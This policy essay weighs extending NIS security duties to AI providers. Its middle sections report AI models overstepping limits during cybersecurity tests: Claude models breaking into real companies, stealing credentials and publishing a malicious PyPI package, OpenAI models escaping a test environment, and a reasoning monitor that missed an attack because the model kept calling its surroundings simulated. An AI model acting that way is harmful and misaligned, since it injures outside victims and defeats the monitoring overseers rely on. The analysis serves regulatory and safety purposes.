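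The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The Commons made changes when it considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider those changes on 7 December. The two Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can become law. The government will then have to consult on the regulations about AI agents and write them.

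## Whether to extend NIS duties to AI companies, and in what form

The clause the Lords agreed in October deals with AI agents that escape human oversight or control. It leaves open whether a company that supplies models should have the same standing duties as a cloud provider, which are to manage the risks to its systems, report significant incidents and accept supervision.

In Britain, Baroness Kidron came closest to proposing this with her amendment to add AI services to the NIS Regulations. Comiter (2019) had earlier proposed compulsory AI security in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. Comiter argued that attacks such as adversarial inputs are a new type because they exploit the way models learn, not mistakes that a programmer could correct. The paper proposed "AI security compliance", modelled on the security rules for businesses that take card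 payments. Organisations would weigh the risk of attack before using AI, change their IT practices to make attacks harder, and prepare a response plan. Regulators would make compliance compulsory for uses where an attack could badly harm society and optional for the rest.

Comiter's scheme puts much of the work on organisations that use AI. That suits models that companies train themselves, like the distributor's forecasting model, but is less suited to hosted models, because their users control neither the training data nor the weights.

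The EU review that led to NIS2 came too early to help with hosted language models. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission organised country visits from June 2019 and collected information from essential services, digital service providers and national authorities. Few businesses depended on hosted language models then. The review due by October 2027 will be the first since many businesses began to depend on them.

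### One failure, many customers

The main argument for covering AI providers is that a single flaw could disrupt many essential services at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different model, and each model independently has a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year. On average, one hospital a year is affected, and the others can take its patients. The chance that ten or more are affected in the same year is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one hospital a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 are affected together.

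This matters only if the hospitals can't work without the model. Nobody appears to have published a count of the essential services that would stop if a particular model stopped working, so the size of the danger is unknown.

NIS2 already applies this reasoning to cloud computing, which it lists as a sector of high criticality. Operators also worry about shared suppliers in general. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) reports an ENISA survey of 1,080 professionals, mostly at large organisations, in which 47% named supply-chain attacks as a top concern for the future. The argument therefore supports covering the providers that essential services rely on heavily, but not every company that sells AI.

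### What customers can't find out

Customers can't inspect a hosted model, and many can't get answers from its provider. The 2023 guidelines focus on providers partly for this reason.

Even suppliers of ordinary technology can be unhelpful. The UK Government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, published in 2022, found that 66% of the operators of essential services that responded faced barriers to managing risks from their suppliers. When asked what the barriers were, 44% mentioned a lack of cooperation from suppliers. Only 9% had the resources to manage risks from both their direct suppliers and companies further up the supply chain.

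A supervisor could require the provider to disclose what it knows about its model, such as test results, recent changes and unresolved flaws. Customers would benefit only if the supervisor or the provider passed the relevant warnings on to them. Supervision would not make the model easier to understand, since even the developer can't interpret the weights.

### Who pays when a model fails

A provider has less reason to prevent a failure when other people bear most of the cost. Suppose a security measure costs €2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious failure from 5% to 3%. A failure would cost the provider €20 million and everyone else €200 million. The measure saves the provider an average of €0.4 million a year, so it isn't worth buying for the provider alone. When everyone's losses are counted, it saves an average of €4.4 million a year, more than twice its price.

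A security breach at an AI company could do more harm to outsiders if it gives an intruder access to a powerful model. Fortune (2026) reported that Mozilla had used a preview of Claude Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An intruder with access to the same model could use it to look for flaws in other people's software, even without copying its weights.

Legal liability could correct the incentive without NIS duties, because a provider that had to compensate its victims would take their losses into account. But victims can sue only if they know someone has harmed them and who it was. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how easily victims can miss both facts.

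### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into the computers of three organisations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet.

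In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took login details and reached several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems. The third model, which was for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

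In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. All four happened in tests built by the same partner.

A NIS reporting deadline would have brought the news forward by only a few days. Anthropic had identified the first three cases by Friday 24 July, began contacting the victims on Monday and published its account on Thursday. A 24-hour deadline would have fallen on Saturday, about three months after the earliest of those three break-ins, in April. Anthropic did not find the January case until August. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

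The deadline might not have applied, because NIS2 requires reports of incidents that significantly affect the services a company provides, and Claude's customers lost no service. A victim covered by NIS2 might have had to report, but the deadline starts running only when a company becomes aware of an incident.

The duty to manage risk would have been more useful, because an ordinary lapse in a supplier's security caused the incidents. NIS2 requires companies to consider the security of their direct suppliers and to check whether their own measures work. A program that tried to open an outside web page before each test would have revealed the connection. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet and watching the logs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It has since set security requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the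 usual safeguards.

The type of monitoring also matters. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted this. A record of network connections doesn't depend on what the model writes, so a supervisor should ask for both types of monitoring.

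The PyPI case also shows a weakness in requiring each company to report only what it knows. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the model had no information about the 15 systems, which fetched the package during normal operation. PyPI's security systems removed the package, the security company had the traces of the theft, and Anthropic had the transcript that identified the attacker. A national response team that received reports from all three could have connected the reports, but only if someone had looked at the transcript in time.

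The evidence for the value of sharing incidents is better. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That announcement led Anthropic to check its own records, and within three days it found its first three cases, break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April. A compulsory report could have the same effect if the authority quickly warned other developers.

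But early reports can be wrong about the cause. In July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet. NIS2 would have required a final report by about 27 August, before Anthropic published the revised explanation. A reporting rule for AI incidents should therefore require a company to correct its report if it later revises its explanation.

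### Cathedral's intrusion

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), they used flaws in other companies' business software after failing for several days to break into Anthropic's own software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on Slack, an office chat service. Anthropic said they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

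The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic, whose programme had offered researchers rewards for finding flaws, accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Neither is a neutral judge, because Cathedral sells cybersecurity tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

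Existing NIS duties fit this case better than they fit the break-ins. The duty to check direct suppliers would extend to the makers of software for sales and personnel records. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the intrusion, quotes Alex Stamos, head of security at the coding company Cognition. Stamos considered the findings significant and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but he also called the problem common and difficult.

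A reporting duty would again have added little. The Chinese report says Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that the company cut off access the same day and informed federal officials. NIS2 might not have required a report, since the intruders were researchers working under a reward programme. If a thief had used the same route to read messages about unreleased models, the loss of trade secrets would probably have been reportable.

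The NIS2 duty is harder to apply to some suppliers. In April, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, partly by guessing its online location. Tom's Hardware reports that they knew Anthropic's naming habits from a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, and that attackers had got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. If Mercor supplied Anthropic directly, the NIS2 duty would have covered Mercor's security, but it would not clearly have required Anthropic to ask which tools Mercor used.

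### Have NIS duties improved security?

The case for extending NIS duties to AI companies depends partly on whether the duties work. There is reasonable evidence that they change what organisations do, but hardly any on whether they reduce the number of successful attacks.

In the British government's 2022 review, 28% of the operators that responded had introduced new security policies because of the NIS Regulations, and 51% had strengthened existing ones. Board support for security had grown at 71% of these operators. The regulators thought most of these improvements would have happened anyway, but more slowly.

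The figures probably make the Regulations look more effective than they are. Only 14% of the regulated organisations replied, and the more diligent ones may have been more willing to. The UK Government also compared its results with a survey in which only 33% of businesses had a formal security policy. But 96% of the operators in its own sample were large, while the other survey covered businesses in general, so size could explain much of the gap. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises such reviews, still judged the evidence sufficient to show that the Regulations were meeting key objectives (RPC, 2022).

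AI providers are more like the digital service providers in the review than the power companies, and the Regulations had a smaller effect on digital providers. Only three of 13 digital providers (23%) said the Regulations had made senior managers give security more priority. The government suggested that digital providers may have had better security to begin with, or that the lighter supervision they received may have had less effect. If the second explanation is right, putting AI providers under the same light supervision would achieve little.

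The review could not establish whether the Regulations had reduced attacks, because nobody knows how many there would have been without them. Reported incidents fell from 13 in 2019 to 12 in 2020, a change far too small to be evidence of an effect.

ENISA's survey gives a similar picture of the EU. Legal requirements were a main reason for security spending at 70% of organisations. 45% said their spending had improved compliance, 41% risk management and 35% the speed or accuracy of detection. Yet 28% took more than three months to patch critical flaws, and 30% had not assessed their security in the past year. CADE's *ENISA report highlights uneven cybersecurity maturity across critical sectors under NIS2* describes another ENISA study in which health, rail and water were among the sectors whose security lagged behind their importance. All of this is survey evidence and can't separate the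 effect of the law from that of growing threats.

The evidence on incident reporting is more discouraging. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom of information requests to collect the reports that British regulators received in 2024. They found 30 cybersecurity incidents, and the energy sector reported nothing that year. The NCSC recorded 89 significant or highly significant incidents in the year to August 2024. The two counts cover different periods, and some of the NCSC's cases probably involved organisations outside the Regulations, so the gap between them doesn't show how many incidents operators failed to report.

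One reason is that the Regulations require reports of incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of a service. All five reportable cyberattacks on healthcare in England were ransomware, which locks a victim's files and is hard to miss. Of the attacks described in American government advisories that year, 36% involved espionage, in which the intruder usually tries not to interrupt anything.

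The same threshold would miss some of the worst attacks on AI companies. In 2024 a British digital service had to report an outage of more than 750,000 user-hours, a loss of data affecting more than 15,000 users in the country, damage of more than £850,000 to a single user, or a risk to public safety. A provider with a million British users would pass the first limit after 45 minutes offline, but the theft of its model weights might not pass any of them, because no customer would lose data or service. Extending the old reporting rule to AI companies would therefore produce reports of outages but very few of theft or backdoors.

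### Continuity and model behaviour

Opponents of an extension can point out that the NIS rules were written to keep services running. By that standard, a chatbot is working normally even when it gives dangerous instructions to a criminal or insults its users. Treating such cases as network security incidents would overwhelm regulators with reports they have no way to judge.

That is a good reason to leave misuse out, but some bad behaviour by a model does threaten a service. If an intruder poisons the distributor's forecasting model, the network may overload even though every computer is running. NIS2 covers damage to the integrity of data and services as well as outages, whether or not an attacker caused them. In an EU summary of NIS incidents cited by Ali and Hicks, system failures caused 51% of incidents and malicious actions caused 37%.

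A workable limit is to cover a model's behaviour only when that behaviour could disrupt an essential service, whatever the cause. The break-ins by Anthropic's models mostly fall outside that limit. They harmed third parties while Anthropic's own services ran as usual, and there is no evidence that an essential service was at risk. A law meant to prevent that kind of harm would need a different purpose from the NIS rules.

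### Neutral law and duplicate duties

Narayan, the British minister, opposed naming AI because he wanted the law to be neutral between technologies. A neutral law goes out of date more slowly, and Lai and Spring's view that AI is a type of software also supports not naming it separately. But the NIS rules already name cloud services and search engines, and identify them by what they do for users rather than how they work.

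A definition of AI providers could follow that model. "A hosted service that other organisations use to produce text, decisions or actions in their own work" would still apply if engineers replaced neural networks with something else. Kidron's wording would not, because it depends on the technique. Comiter's point about new types of attack can go into guidance, which regulators can revise without changing the law.

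The objection about duplication is stronger in the EU than in Britain, because a large provider could already have to report one theft of weights under several EU laws. Another report would take time from the people trying to contain the intruder. Britain faced a similar problem in 2018 and left banks out of the NIS Regulations because they already had equivalent rules. A similar exemption could work for AI if it applied to each duty separately. A provider that had reported a theft to the AI Office would not have to report it again, but it would still have to plan for outages, which the AI Act's rules for the largest models mostly don't cover.

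### Regulators without specialists

Supporters of an extension say that NIS supervisors and reporting channels already exist, so extending the rules could be quicker than setting up a new agency. Opponents reply that these supervisors know little about AI. Both points are correct. The 2022 review found that British regulators needed more resources to enforce the existing rules, and the government could not explain why they were not using their enforcement powers where this was merited.

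Recruitment would be slow. In ENISA's survey, 76% of organisations had trouble attracting security staff, and the European Commission put the EU's shortage at 299,000 people in 2024. Specialists who also understand machine learning are presumably rarer.

An electricity regulator could not carry out an investigation like Anthropic's on its own. To look for further break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It then gave the research organisation METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent inquiry, initially for eight weeks.

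If the law covered only a few very large providers, one expert team could serve every sector's regulator, and the providers could pay for independent assessments. Britain's AI Security Institute is an obvious home for such a team. The institute would need supervision too, since it reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

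### Attacks without a fix, models without an operator

Prompt injection has no cure, so a law that required secure models would fail, but NIS2 requires only proportionate measures. Regulators already take a similar approach to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic. Companies can't stop criminals from launching these attacks, but regulators still expect them to prepare. Both of the cyber incidents reported to Ofcom under the Regulations in 2024 were denial-of-service attacks.

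For prompt injection, a supervisor could check how quickly the provider can block a new attack, warn its customers and help them limit an agent's permissions. Providers can do all of this, and an assessor can time each step. A vague duty could lead providers to write long policy documents and do little else. ENISA's figures on patching suggest that many organisations are slow to patch even when a complete fix exists.

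The NIS rules are harder to apply to AI models with published weights, because the developer doesn't run a service. The duties should fall on whoever runs a copy of the model as a service for others.

This leaves a gap when many hosts run the same model. If 40 small hosts each ran it for 25 hospitals, 1,000 hospitals would depend on one set of weights, but a rule for hosts with at least 50 hospitals would cover none of these hosts. A joint supply-chain assessment under NIS2 could examine the model, but it could not require the developer to repair the copies.

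### Five forms the law could take

The five options differ mainly in who has to act. In the table, "essential services" means all organisations that the NIS rules cover for reasons other than AI.

| Form | Who has duties | What they must report | Arguments it meets | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Essential services, and AI providers that happen to fit an existing category | Significant incidents in their own services | Neutral law; no new duplication | Providers outside the categories |
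| Duties through customers | Essential services, which pass terms on by contract | Customers report to the authority; providers report to customers | Neutral law; open weights, because the customer is the operator | Shared failures; customers with little bargaining power; harm to strangers |
| Critical suppliers | Providers that a regulator designates | Incidents that could disrupt the essential service | Shared failures; customers' lack of information; existing channels | Providers that no regulator has noticed; harm to strangers |
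| New AI category with a threshold | Every hosted-model provider above a set level of reliance | Outages, theft of weights, tampering and serious faults | The same as for critical suppliers, plus unreported thefts | Developers of published weights; most harm to strangers |
| AI-specific law | Developers and providers, however they release a model | Dangerous behaviour and loss of control, as well as theft | Harm to strangers; model behaviour and misuse; part of the open-weights problem | Existing supervisors, unless the law uses them; risk of duplication |

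Making no change would take little effort. In the EU, most large providers would have NIS duties without a new law if the authorities announced that a hosted model which businesses sign up for online is a cloud service. A court might disagree, though, and the announcement would not cover providers whose services fell outside the definition. In Britain, ministers would also have to accept that the bill applies to AI companies in a way they have avoided stating.

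Regulating AI companies through their customers builds on a duty essential services already have. It also leaves decisions about an agent's permissions to the people who know what the agent does. But a hospital has little influence over a large AI laboratory, and many operators struggle even with ordinary suppliers, according to the British figures. Standard contract terms and a shared assessment that every customer could use would help. Neither would have helped the victims of Anthropic's tests, because they had no contract with Anthropic.

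A regulator that designates critical suppliers can concentrate on real dependence, such as a hospital's reliance on a model that schedules ambulances. But someone has to discover that dependence first. The 2022 review found that Britain needed to do more to designate the right organisations, and those were power companies and hospitals, which are much easier to find than a model inside another firm's software. The provider would also have no duties while the regulator was deciding whether to designate it.

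### Setting the threshold for a new category

A new AI category would give providers more certainty, because they could check whether they were covered before anyone designated them. Much would depend on the threshold, and neither training computation nor staff numbers measure how many services rely on a model.

A threshold based on reliance would fit the NIS rules better. For example, the law could cover a provider if at least 50 essential services (an illustrative number) used its models for work that they could not do another way within a day. The distributor's agent would not count, because staff can write work orders by hand. A forecasting model with a tested backup would not count either. This threshold would take essential services' preparations into account and exclude providers whose failure would only cause inconvenience.

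Providers often don't know which services depend on them, because a hospital, for example, may get a model through a software firm. Essential services would therefore have to list the AI models behind their important systems once a year, asking their suppliers where necessary. The authority would combine the lists to produce the missing count of how many services depend on each model. Because the lists could be up to a year out of date, the authority would also need the power to designate a fast-growing provider before the next lists are due.

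The category would need its own reporting rule, since a test based on continuity would miss attacks that don't interrupt service. A short list of reportable incidents might include long outages, copying of secret weights, tampering with the training data or weights of a model in use, and faults that could make many customers' agents act dangerously. Provisional reports should be brief and easy to correct. A regular count would be enough for attacks that the provider blocked.

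This form would have applied to Cathedral's intrusion mainly through the duty to check suppliers, assuming enough essential services relied on Claude. It would have applied to the break-ins only if the law made clear that test environments count as part of a provider's systems. Leaving them out would be hard to justify, because the models in those tests were more dangerous than the released versions, which have extra safeguards.

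### A separate law for AI

An AI-specific law could deal with harm to people who have no connection to the provider or its customers. It could require a developer to isolate its tests, report any model that breaks into outside systems and tell the victims, even if no service had stopped. It could also set conditions that a developer must meet before publishing a model's weights. The Record reported that the incidents had raised questions about liability, disclosure standards and containment. The NIS rules address only parts of these.

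The drawback is that creating another set of definitions, supervisors and deadlines takes time and money. The EU has already done much of this work with the AI Act, so it could amend the Act to cover harmful behaviour during tests more clearly. Britain has no equivalent law. Its clause on AI agents puts a rule about model behaviour in a network security bill, which avoids creating a new agency but gives the task to regulators whose expertise is in power, health or communications.

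A country could combine a narrow NIS category for widely used hosted models with separate rules for dangerous behaviour. The NIS category would require providers to keep their services secure and available, and the separate rules would apply even if every customer was satisfied. Some incidents would fall under both, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's supplier and interrupting the supplier's service. The developer should then be able to send one report through the existing NIS channel, and the receiving authority could pass the questions about the model to specialists.
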